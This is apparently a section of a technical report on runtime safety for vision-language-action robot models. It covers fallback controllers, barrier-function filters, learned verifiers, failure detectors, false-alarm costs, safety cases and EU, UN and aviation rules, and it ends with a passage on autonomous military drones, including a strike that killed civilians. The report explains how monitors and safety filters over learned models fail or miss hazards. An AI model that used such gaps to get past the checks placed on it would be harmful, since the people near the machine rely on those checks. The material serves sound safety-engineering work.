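A state is safe only if the fallback controller can still prevent a collision. A robot moving at 2 metres per second towards a shelf 10 centimetres away hasn't hit anything, but no fallback can stop it in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) therefore starts from a backup set, a group of safe states in which the fallback controller can keep the machine indefinitely. For the warehouse robot, these are the states in which it is standing still. The check simulates the model's command followed by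 braking, and permits the command only if the robot would come to rest without hitting anything.

Suppose the brakes act 0.3 seconds after an obstacle comes into view, including the wait for the next check, and then slow the robot by 2 metres per second squared. From 2 metres per second it needs

2 × 0.3 + 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 metres

so the fallback has to take over while the robot still has at least 1.6 metres of clear space. At 1 metre per second it needs only 0.55 metres. These distances are for a shelf, which stays where it is. For a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the gate from the verification example would need 3.73 metres with this longer delay.

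On a wet floor, where the robot decelerates at only 1 metre per second squared, even the shelf needs 2.6 metres. If one rule has to cover every floor, the robot must keep that distance everywhere. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating the safe region from current conditions and choosing among several fallback controllers. The warehouse robot could then use 1.6 metres in dry aisles and 2.6 in wet ones. But the safety argument would also depend on detecting wet floors, because a missed puddle could cause a collision.

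The operator also needs a rule for returning control to the VLA. If the VLA regains control as soon as 1.6 metres are clear, the robot may alternate between driving and braking. Requiring 2 clear metres would prevent most of this.

A second copy of the VLA would be a poor fallback because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes, copies of a learned component can share its design faults.

### Altering the command with a barrier function

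A switching design does nothing until the last safe moment and then brakes hard, which could throw a box off the robot. A control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero, so a machine that starts safe stays safe.

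For a robot that should stay half a metre from a shelf, h can be d − 0.5, where d is the distance in metres. Driving towards the shelf at speed v reduces h at rate v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away, 1 metre per second at 1.5 metres, and half a metre per second at 1 metre. The most it ever has to slow is 2 metres per second squared, which is the limit of its brakes. With α = 2, it could keep full speed until 1.5 metres, but would then have to slow by 4 metres per second squared. It would hit the safety margin even though the formula would still appear to guarantee safety.

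The filter must also account for the 0.3-second delay, which it can do by using the distance the robot will have left when the command takes effect, d − 0.3v. The robot then starts slowing 3.1 metres from the shelf, compared with 2.1 metres for a switching rule that leaves the same half-metre gap. It slows more gently, but travels somewhat slower in narrow aisles. Jäger and colleagues add that such filters can chatter, meaning the commands jump back and forth rapidly.

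When a robot can move in several directions, the filter searches for the permitted command closest to the one the model proposed. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) applies this method to π0.5 on a robot arm. The filter surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five egg-shaped volumes and keeps them away from another volume around an object the arm should avoid. In simulation, the share of attempts that disturbed the object fell from 66% to 27%, while task success fell only from 63% to 61%. On a real arm, contacts fell from 11 in 16 attempts to 3 in 16, and completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

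The 27% rate is far above the zero that the proof seems to imply. The proof holds only if the object is stationary, its shape and position are known exactly, the arm starts from a safe point and a safe command is always available. In Agarwal's tests, when the object moved 30 centimetres during the task, the unfiltered arm disturbed it in 46% of attempts and the filtered arm in 22%. With perfect information about shape and position, the filtered arm still disturbed the object in 18% of attempts, so better cameras alone wouldn't solve the problem. Other likely causes are that the filter only approximates how the wrist and forearm will move and doesn't guard the upper arm.

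If the filter finds no safe command, it carries out the VLA's original one. This may be acceptable for a laboratory test with a bottle, but near people the arm should stop instead.

The filter takes about 2 milliseconds per movement, while each call to the VLA takes 177, so the filter is fast enough to use. A bigger problem is that the VLA gets no new image until its action chunk is finished, so its actions may keep moving the arm towards the object while the filter keeps pushing it back. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) presents a filter that adjusts the whole chunk at once. In a real-world test, the arm went round a fragile bottle and completed its task.

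### Networks that judge proposed movements

A barrier function requires a formula that defines what is dangerous. Some researchers have instead trained a network to judge whether a proposed movement is good.

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-VLA*, built such a verifier from about 1.3 million simulated action chunks. When it rejects a chunk, the VLA starts from new random noise and proposes another, up to five in total. The average success rate across 40,000 simulated attempts rose from 30.8% to 37.6%. Picking one of five proposals at random gave no consistent improvement, so the gain came from the verifier's judgement. In a separate test, the verifier let through 2% of the bad chunks and rejected 4.9% of the good ones.

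The system is unsuitable as a safety component in its published form because it doesn't check the first 20 steps of a task, and because after five rejections it carries out the rejected chunk with the best score. It also raises the computing time per step from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds, and the warehouse robot would travel almost another metre in the added time.

A much smaller verifier is faster. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had π0.5 propose two action chunks at a time and trained a network with under a million parameters to pick the better one. The network learned from the successes and failures of the VLA's earlier attempts. On a real arm, with 50 trials on each of three tasks, the average success rate was 67.3% with the verifier and 44.7% without it. The improvement on one task, taking a cube out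 of a drawer, could be due to chance. In simulation, the verifier raised the success rate by only 3.5 percentage points, to 82.3%.

The small network added only 5% to the time per decision in simulation. Hsieh and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra as the judge, but it took 7.4 seconds per decision and chose no better. However, the small network needs separate training for each task, which is a serious drawback for a robot that should accept any order.

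Both studies measured only task success. A verifier that picks the better of two movements can't help if both would close the gripper on someone's hand, and the one Hsieh and colleagues built has no option to stop. The operator could use a verifier like this so that the arm drops fewer boxes, while a separate component decides when the arm must stop.

### Failure detectors and unfamiliar inputs

A failure detector monitors the whole attempt and raises an alarm when the robot seems to be failing. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that reads the VLA's internal numbers just before they become movements. The paper reports that these numbers look similar across tasks when the robot is failing, for example after it misses a grasp. A network of one or two layers converts them into a failure score in less than a millisecond.

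On simulated tasks it had never been trained on, the detector's ROC-AUC was 78 out of 100. This means that, given one failed and one successful attempt chosen at random, it would give the failed attempt the higher score 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The detector is therefore useful, but an operator couldn't rely on it to protect anyone.

The researchers set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, using scores from earlier successful attempts. If they choose a limit of 5%, the detector raises a false alarm in at most 5% of successful attempts. The limit doesn't apply to missed failures, and it holds only if the earlier attempts resemble those the system makes in use.

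Failure detectors may be least reliable in new conditions, where an operator most needs them. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. For the model π0, the *SAFE* detector scored 0.41, averaged over nine alarm settings. Adding changed scenes and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data raised this to 0.54, but flagging every attempt as a failure would have scored 0.73. For another model, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for flagging every attempt.

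Another approach is to raise an alarm whenever the input differs from the training data. Both new scenes and hardware faults can cause such differences. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred images and a camera mount so worn that it vibrates. They also advise developers to decide in advance what the machine should do after each kind of alarm.

For a general model, unfamiliar inputs are part of normal work. A worker may ask for something no one has asked for before, and the robot may do it well. An alarm for every unfamiliar order would stop the robot on the jobs that justified buying a VLA. Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs also did worse than *SAFE* on new tasks, with two well-known ones scoring 66 and 71.

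The operator can avoid part of this problem by measuring physical conditions directly. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes how to do this for a self-parking car. Sensors report fog, rain, light and speed, and a probability model uses these readings to estimate how far to trust the object detector. A program also learned limits for these conditions from simulated drives. One of its rules forbids speeds above 44 km/h in a certain range of light, fog and sun angle, but another permits speeds above 57 km/h in the same range unless the rain is very heavy. Because the rules conflict, people should review learned limits before a machine uses them.

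### Asking a vision-language model whether danger is near

A general vision-language model might recognise danger that no formula describes. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on recordings from robots moving indoors and through outdoor crowds. The models had to label each of 34,912 moments as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

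The best accuracy was 73%, but 72% of the moments were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have done almost as well. No model in any configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe moments.

The models did better at warning beforehand. The best configurations gave some warning before 84 of 86 unsafe events. To be useful, though, a warning has to leave enough time to react and brake. It also can't come so early that the robot would be stopping for a danger that is still far off. Farooq and colleagues calculated the minimum as

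reaction time + speed ÷ braking deceleration + a safety margin

which for the warehouse robot is 0.3 + 2 ÷ 2 = 1.3 seconds plus the margin. They accepted warnings up to five seconds earlier than the minimum. By this test, the best configuration gave a well-timed warning for only 19 of the 86 events, and most of the other warnings came too early. A model that warns almost all the time would also cover nearly every event, so the figure of 84 means little without the timing.

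These models were not trained for the job. Larger models would probably recognise more, but they may respond too late to help.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a monitor checks the warehouse robot ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. The robot stops for no reason every

10,000 ÷ 10 = 1,000 seconds

or about every 17 minutes. That is 29 stops in an eight-hour shift. If a worker needs two minutes to inspect and restart the robot each time, one robot takes up almost an hour of staff time per shift, and ten robots take up more than one full-time job. To have only one false stop per shift, the monitor could make only one error in 288,000 checks.

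Published verifiers fall far short of this. The verifier from Sun and colleagues rejects 4.9% of good chunks. If each chunk lasted half a second and each rejection stopped the robot, it would stop about every ten seconds.

False alarms also make people less careful. If a real danger occurs once per shift, 29 of every 30 alarms are false. Workers will learn to press the restart button without looking, and someone may eventually switch the monitor off.

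Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay braking by a tenth of a second. If errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to one in 100 million, or about one every 116 days of continuous running. The real improvement would be much smaller because errors tend to come in runs. For example, sunlight from a window can confuse a camera for several seconds.

A milder response to uncertain alarms may work better. The robot could slow to half a metre per second, a speed from which it can stop in 21 centimetres. It would stop completely only if the alarm continued or the laser scanner also detected something close. Each false alarm would then delay the job by only a few seconds. Barrier filters already have this advantage, since they usually change a movement without ending the job. Agarwal's filter corrected about a quarter of all movements, and the arm still completed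 nearly as many tasks as without it.

### Limits on force and limits on meaning

A program can limit speed, force, position or distance without understanding the scene. For example, it can keep a gripper's force below a fixed limit by comparing the force with that limit, whether the gripper is holding a box or a hand.

"Do not hand a child a knife" is a different kind of limit because the check has to recognise a child, a knife and the start of a handover, even if the knife is half hidden in a cloth. The VLA has to recognise the same things to behave well, so a check that catches its mistakes has to interpret the scene at least as well as the VLA does.

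| Limit | What the check needs | Can a simple component enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never drive faster than 2 metres per second | Wheel speed | Yes |
| Never squeeze harder than a set force | A force sensor | Yes |
| Never move the arm when anyone is within reach | Distance to the nearest object | Yes, if it treats every unexpected object as a person |
| Never touch the glass bottle | Which object is the bottle, then its distance | Only after something else has identified the bottle |
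| Never spill the contents of a bag | How the contents will move | No, but a learned barrier may help |
| Never hand a child a knife | The meaning of the scene | No |

Checking for a short list of forbidden objects is an easier task because it answers a single question, and a narrow detector trained only on knives may well find them more reliably than a VLA. But no list covers every way a robot could hurt someone with ordinary things, such as leaning a pallet against a door, leaving a strap across a walkway or putting a box of batteries beside a heater.

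Even a limit that looks purely geometric can depend on identifying the right object. In Agarwal's system, a vision-language model first names the object to avoid. In 6 of 624 simulated attempts it gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter applied the same mathematics to the wrong object and did not protect the intended one.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) trains a network to estimate h from camera images, so that a filter can intervene gradually to keep a robot arm from spilling a bag. Without a filter, the arm's policy always spilled the bag, while a switching filter prevented nearly all movement of the bag. The barrier condition is the same as before, but any guarantee is only as good as the network's estimate of h. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper about checking changes to cloud computing systems, makes the same distinction between shields, which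 can enforce formal limits, and checks on meaning, which remain probabilistic.

A larger model may understand the scene better than the VLA, but it is usually too slow to control the robot itself. It can still check each order before the robot moves, when a wait of several seconds does no harm, and reject, for example, an order to bring a knife to a child. The check doesn't help if a child arrives after the robot has set off. Rules about whom a military drone may attack have the same weakness, because the people in the scene can change after the check.

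Operators can often replace a limit that depends on meaning with a physical one. The warehouse operator can keep children out of the building and knives off the shelves the robot can reach. Barcodes can mark boxes that must stay away from heat, so that a short program can enforce the rule. These measures give up some of the generality that made the VLA attractive, but engineers can test them.

### When stopping is dangerous

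All of this is easier for the warehouse robot because it can usually stop safely. An aeroplane can't stop in the air. A small drone with rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs out, so its fallback must be to fly to a landing place.

The drone therefore has to keep enough charge for that flight. A barrier function can express this as

h = flight time left in the battery − time needed to reach the nearest landing place

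When the drone flies away from its only landing place, h falls by two seconds every second, because the drone uses a second of charge and adds a second to the flight back. With ten minutes of charge, the drone has to turn round after five, and sooner if there may be a headwind. False alarms are also a bigger problem in the air. With the monitor from the warehouse example, the drone would make an unnecessary landing every 17 minutes.

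In traffic, hard braking can cause a crash. Suppose two cars are travelling 30 metres apart at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the one in front brakes hard because of a false alarm. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car covers 45 metres before it starts to slow, so it will hit the first car even if its brakes are equally good.

A better fallback keeps to the lane, slows gradually and pulls over where there is room. It has to find the lane, the other vehicles and a place to stop, perhaps just after the main model's cameras have failed. A controller that can do this is no longer simple, and engineers have to verify it and give it its own working sensors. For aircraft, *GURU* similarly uses a validated detect-and-avoid algorithm as the trusted layer beneath the learned one.

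The check also has to ensure that the fallback will remain possible. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes methods that test this before a manoeuvre begins. For example, a car about to overtake on a two-lane road should pull out only if, at every moment until it has passed, it will be able to either finish or drop back. If the check runs only once an oncoming lorry is close, the car may no longer be able to do either.

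Even in the warehouse, stopping can be the wrong response. A robot that halts in front of a fire exit blocks the way out, so its fallback should include moving aside when the fire alarm sounds. An arm that freezes with its gripper closed on a worker's hand keeps the hand trapped, but if it always opens its gripper, it may drop a heavy box on someone's foot. If a trapped hand produces a different reading from a box, a force sensor can help determine whether to open the gripper. The operator should test this with a padded dummy hand and give workers a way to open the gripper manually when the power is off.

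## Making the safety case and getting civilian approval

The warehouse operator now has test plans, a proof about the gate and rules for when the robot should stop. An outside inspector or insurer still has to judge whether these show that the robot is safe, and the safety case is the document they use to do so.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the main parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses at most one person in 10,000 encounters". Evidence establishes a fact, for example a log of 77,500 recorded encounters in which the detector missed two people. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, in this case the statistics behind the test plan.

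Every safety argument also rests on assumptions, and engineers should write them down beside it so that an inspector can ask whether they still hold. This one assumes that next year's encounters will resemble the recorded ones. If the company gives its staff dark winter coats, the log is still accurate, but it no longer supports the claim.

Engineers divide a large claim into smaller ones until a test, a measurement or a proof can settle each. For the warehouse robot, the top claim could be: "While carrying boxes in this building, the robot hits a person in at most one of 10 million encounters, and its other risks are acceptably low." With the narrow models, the next level might look like this:

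| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A. The stated operating conditions match the building | Several weeks of measurements of light, floor and foot traffic | Nobody rearranges the building without telling the engineers |
| B. The requirements cover every harm, and each belongs to a component | A list linking each harm to a requirement, a component and a test | The hazard analysis found every serious harm |
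| C. The detector's training images cover the people it will meet | Counts of images by clothing, posture, distance and light | These are the differences that matter |
| D. The detector, the route planner and the arm skills meet their limits | Recorded encounters, generated maps and test lifts | The tests resemble future work |
| E. The gate stops the robot when another part is wrong | A proof about its code, clean approaches and braking tests | Nobody is hidden from the scanner |
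| F. The robot stays as tested | Locked software versions and a retest after every change | Nobody can install software another way |

The top claim follows only if all six are true. Claim B is especially useful after an accident. If the robot drives into a forbidden area, investigators can use the list to find the route planner and the tests it passed.

### The same safety case with a VLA

Most of this evidence changes when a VLA replaces the three narrow parts.

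| Claim | What happens to its usual evidence | What the operator could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| A. Operating conditions | Weaker, because workers can ask for anything | A written list of permitted tasks, and a log of all orders |
| B. Traceability | Lost, because one network does everything | Requirements for the whole robot and for the gate |
| C. Training data | Lost, because the operator can't examine the supplier's web data | Physical tests written by people who haven't seen the training data |
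| D. Performance | Still available, but much more expensive | Separate tests for each kind of order |
| E. The gate | Kept | The same proof, with more approaches |
| F. No untested changes | Lost if the supplier can change the model remotely | A fixed copy on the robot, which only the operator can replace |

Lee and colleagues explain that claims B and F are weaker because developers discover many of a large model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and because a supplier may change the model without notice. Their worked example is a system that evaluates government tenders, so it shows little about how well their templates suit a machine that can injure someone.

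Losing claim C matters less than it may seem, because complete training data is only an indirect reason to expect good performance, while claim D rests on direct measurements of it. But the two claims used to support each other. If the tests included nobody in a wheelchair, a count of the training images might have exposed the gap. That check isn't available with the VLA, so the tests have to be broad enough on their own.

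An operator may want to make up for the missing evidence by arguing that the VLA is at least as safe as the old stack. This works if the old robot has a long accident record and both systems do the same jobs. The comparison can't cover the new spoken orders, because the old robot never carried them out. Lee and colleagues also warn that the system used for comparison has often never been formally certified.

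A better safety case would rely mostly on claim E to address collisions. The operator could then make narrower claims about the VLA, mainly about dropped boxes and trapped hands, which the gate doesn't prevent.

### Stating where a general model may work

Claim A needs an operational design domain (ODD), which is hard to state for a vision-language-action (VLA) model because nobody designed it for a particular set of conditions.

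For a narrow detector, engineers can start from its abilities. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance list what their self-parking car must do, such as detecting an obstacle, and note that this depends on weather, light and the angle of the sun. For each hazard, they then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to cause it. This analysis produces measurable limits, such as a limit on rainfall in centimetres per hour.

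A VLA has no complete list of abilities, but engineers can still derive its physical operating conditions from recorded operation. The method from Christensen and colleagues scores a new condition by how close it is to recorded ones. Suppose a robot has worked at 2 metres per second in normal indoor light (300 lux) and at 1 metre per second in dim aisles (100 lux), where it slows down. An expert might write down "100 to 300 lux, 1 to 2 metres per second", which would permit full speed in a dim aisle, a combination the robot has never tried.

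For brightness b and speed v, with widths of 50 lux and 0.25 metres per second, the score from each record is

αᵢ = exp(−½[((b − bᵢ)/50)² + ((v − vᵢ)/0.25)²])

At full speed in a dim aisle, each of the two records gives e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, and the combined score is 0.0007. At 280 lux and 1.9 metres per second, the score is about 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, only the second condition is inside the ODD.

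Engineers choose the threshold using held-out job records, so that it wrongly excludes at most, say, 1% of acceptable jobs. If they know of a condition that should be excluded, the method narrows the scores around nearby records until it is.

Christensen and colleagues tested this on artificial data and an aviation example. For a robot, the main weakness is that the records show where it has operated, not necessarily where it operates safely, so someone still has to decide which records count as acceptable.

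For spoken orders, the operator could define permitted tasks instead of permitted sentences. The robot might be allowed only to carry closed boxes of up to 10 kilograms between aisles 1 to 12 and the six benches, avoiding any place a worker names. Workers could phrase an order however they liked, but the robot would show which permitted task it had understood and wait for confirmation. It would refuse to carry a ladder, even if the model could do it well. The testers and the inspector could then check the robot against a defined set of tasks.

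### Road vehicles

The main new rule for driverless vehicles is UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It was one of the global rules adopted in June 2026 but is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 28 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object.

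According to GlobalAutoRegs's report from the negotiations, the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life and must show that their simulators are credible. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). A parallel text with similar requirements is meant for countries that don't use UN approvals, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

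This specifies the function, driving in conditions the manufacturer states, but not the software design, so a single end-to-end network could qualify if its safety case is good enough. After an update that affects the approval, the manufacturer must tell the approval authority, which decides whether to extend the approval or require new tests. That decision is harder for an end-to-end network, because there is no list of altered components to show what needs retesting.

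Three voluntary standards help manufacturers build the safety case:

- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera model that mistakes a white lorry for the sky. Most dangerous VLA errors are of this kind. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and requires work to shrink the hazardous groups.
- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in cars. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the component and its data from those for the vehicle, which is difficult for a model that another company trained on web data.
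- UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must address, without a pass mark. It also requires measurements in service that show when a claim has stopped being true.

All three can accommodate a general model, and all three expect developers to revisit the evidence after a change.

### Machinery and robots

The warehouse robot comes under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. The regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with varying autonomy. The control system of such a machine must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep each record for a year.

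A "defined task" implies a fixed function, though perhaps a broad one. "Carry boxes between these aisles and benches" should qualify, but "do whatever a worker asks" almost certainly wouldn't.

An independent assessment body must examine any self-evolving machine-learning system that performs a safety function, as the European Parliament explains. It is still unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before it reaches the customer, as most VLAs do. Intertek (2025), a certification company, thinks the term's legal meaning depends on what a system can do as well as when it learns, so it might include a frozen model. The official guide, which won't be legally binding, could help, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that its drafters had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions.

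The operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping the VLA out of the safety functions. A laser scanner and the gate would then prevent collisions, and the VLA would only propose movements. But if the risk assessment relies on the VLA to steer round people, the VLA is performing a safety function, even if the paperwork doesn't describe it as one.

The law makes anyone who carries out a "substantial modification" responsible as a manufacturer. A later change counts as one only if the original manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain kinds of new protection. Replacing the robot's narrow models with a VLA and adding a gate would probably count, so the warehouse operator might have to reassess the whole robot. But a later update that made the VLA rougher with boxes might not count, because it would require retraining rather than a new guard.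 Taken literally, the definition misses some of the updates that matter most for a learned model.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will affect robots less directly than many companies expected. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the existing safety requirements apply in full, including to vision systems that detect people, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

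For products that remain directly under the Act, the high-risk rules apply from the same date in 2028. According to Cooley (2026), manufacturers may keep selling a model already on the market, but they lose this exemption if they significantly change its design. A separate date, 2 December 2027, applies to high-risk uses such as recruitment and education, not to AI built into products.

The amended Act defines a safety component partly by its purpose and partly by what happens if it fails. A VLA marketed purely as a convenience could therefore still count as a safety component, because its failure could injure someone.

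Industrial standards have stricter numerical requirements. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers the robot arm and its installation, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks such as the wheeled base. ISO 3691-4 requires person detection at "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing this by trials alone would take about three million failure-free hours, or 34 years with ten robots running day and night. Makers of certified laser scanners show that they meet this level by analysing simple hardware with known failure rates, but nobody can do the same for a VLA. The VLA can still command the robot, as long as certified equipment can stop the robot. After a change to the robot's tasks or software, the company that installed it should repeat the risk assessment.

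### Aircraft

Aviation rules are the hardest for a general model to meet. An aircraft system has to perform its intended function, and the software standard DO-178C requires developers to trace code to requirements so that the program does nothing unplanned. Nobody can trace a neural network's parameters to requirements like this. A general model conflicts with these rules more than a narrow one does, because its unplanned abilities are the reason for using it.

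The European regulator, EASA, has been developing separate guidance for machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper covers models that stop learning before use, in systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more advanced automation for later. Christensen and colleagues note that EASA also applies an ODD to each AI component. A component's ODD could then be narrower than the aircraft's, with conventional software taking over outside it. The July 2026 amendments require future EU aviation rules on AI safety components to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

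The US regulator, the FAA, published a roadmap in 2024 that separates AI that is fixed before use from AI that keeps learning in service. The roadmap favours starting with low-risk uses. Both regulators require approval for changes to an approved design, which would include retraining a model.

There is no obvious way for a general model to get approval to control an airliner, though it could advise the pilot or propose movements for a conventional safety layer to check. Small drones are a more likely starting point, because the least strict rules, which cover flights where a pilot can intervene, don't require certified flight software.

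### What each rule requires

| Rule | Does it assume a fixed function? | Does it allow a general model? | What does it require after an update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Driving in stated conditions | Yes, with a convincing safety case | Monitoring, and a decision by the authority if the approval is affected |
| ISO 21448 | A specified function | Yes | New analysis of hazardous situations |
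| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specified requirements for each AI component | Yes, but evidence about data is hard to get | New evidence for the changed component |
| UL 4600 | No fixed design | Yes | A revised safety case |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A defined task and movement space | Yes, within those limits | Records of safety software versions for five years, and a new assessment after a substantial modification |
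| ISO 10218 | Tasks named in the risk assessment | Yes, beneath certified safety equipment | A new risk assessment |
| EASA guidance | An intended function and an ODD | Mainly in assisting roles | Approval of the changed design |
| FAA roadmap | An intended function | Low-risk uses first | Approval of the changed design |

### Getting an update approved

None of these rules lets a company ignore an update, but repeating every test each month would be impractical. The operator can list in advance the kinds of update it expects and the claims it must recheck after each kind. Compiling the VLA to run faster or training it on new packaging requires rechecking claim D, and adding a new kind of task requires rechecking both A and D. Claim E still holds after all three changes if engineers confirm that the new version can't bypass or delay the gate.

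Zheng and colleagues recommend giving the written assumptions and guarantees version numbers, so that they change with the model, its data and its operating conditions. An inspector could then see which evidence belongs to which version. The operator should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

The FDA, the US medical regulator, already approves some updates in advance. A developer describes the planned changes and how they will be tested, and can then make them without a new application. This might work for robots too, although the effects of retraining a VLA are harder to describe beforehand than those of adjusting a program that reads X-rays.

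### Whether present standards are enough

The case for the present standards is that most of them set goals and leave the design open. Siddartha Khastgir, in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomes the UN rules as "technology neutral". Rules written around today's VLAs could be out of date before they took effect, and might block safer designs. If a company can't produce the evidence for a general model, the approval authority can refuse to approve the model under the existing rules.

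The opposing argument is that a goal is of little use without agreement on how to show that a system meets it. Two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different decisions. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concern that existing standards only partly cover the new AI requirements. The FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

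The present rules are probably adequate for a warehouse robot whose scanner and gate can prevent a collision without relying on the VLA. They are much less adequate for a home robot that has to recognise when a child is in danger, or a car that relies solely on its driving network to catch that network's mistakes. For those machines, the most useful addition would be an agreed test of whether a model understands enough of the scene, using material the manufacturer hasn't seen.

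## Judging general models in military drones and vehicles

Civilian approval rules don't cover weapons. Each country's armed forces test and approve their own, and outsiders rarely get to read the evidence. Someone testing an armed drone or reviewing its legality needs most of what an inspector of warehouse robots needs, such as stated operating conditions, failure rates and a plan for updates. But a weapon is meant to do harm, so the reviewer also has to judge whether it will harm only the people and objects that may be attacked under the law of armed conflict.

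### What armed forces have fielded

Most military AI in use is narrow. Steckler (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that Russia and Ukraine each build millions of unmanned systems a year, and that the vast majority are far from autonomous. Some carry a vision model that recognises a few types of military equipment. Others can continue towards a target the pilot has picked if the radio link fails. AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their target from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, although the strikes remain imprecise. These percentages count only arrivals, so a reviewer can't use them to assess who was near the target.

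Pilots still matter a great deal. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025, which suggests that software can't yet do their job.

General models have so far had more effect at headquarters than in weapons. The US targeting system Maven began with narrow vision models and now also uses Anthropic's language model Claude. According to an official whom Steckler cites, vision models raised the number of targets that staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000. Spending ten minutes checking each of 5,000 targets would take 833 hours a day, or about 70 people working 12-hour shifts. With fewer people, each check gets shorter, so a general model can weaken human judgement without being part of any weapon.

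### The V2U and the strike in Zaporizhzhia

A few Russian drones appear to choose targets without a person. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found no equipment for an operator to control them, but enough computing power to run vision software. V2Us also flew through jamming, selected targets and coordinated in groups.

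"Likely" is about the right word, because a missing radio shows that nobody was steering the drone, but a person may still have chosen the target before launch. *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians*, from the news site DroneXL (2026), mentions V2U flights on which a person picked the objective and software handled only the last stretch. Steckler writes that all unmanned systems still need at least one pilot, which contradicts Bondar's conclusion unless Steckler means only Ukrainian systems.

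The evidence is better for a strike on 6 July 2026, which DroneXL describes based on a New York Times investigation. A cheaper Russian drone, the Molniya, killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Operators sent the drone towards the station, and its software picked the exact target once it was close. The drone then failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

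| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was steering the drone | The wreckage had no radio antenna, and no drone in its group was transmitting | Strong |
| Software chose the target | Officials could read the code that listed which objects to attack | Fairly strong, though outsiders can't check the code |
| The target was a propane tank | The drone's training, and earlier attacks on similar targets | An inference, since the drone never reached its target |
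| The model was narrow | The code, and an engineer's description of software trained to find specific objects | Likely |

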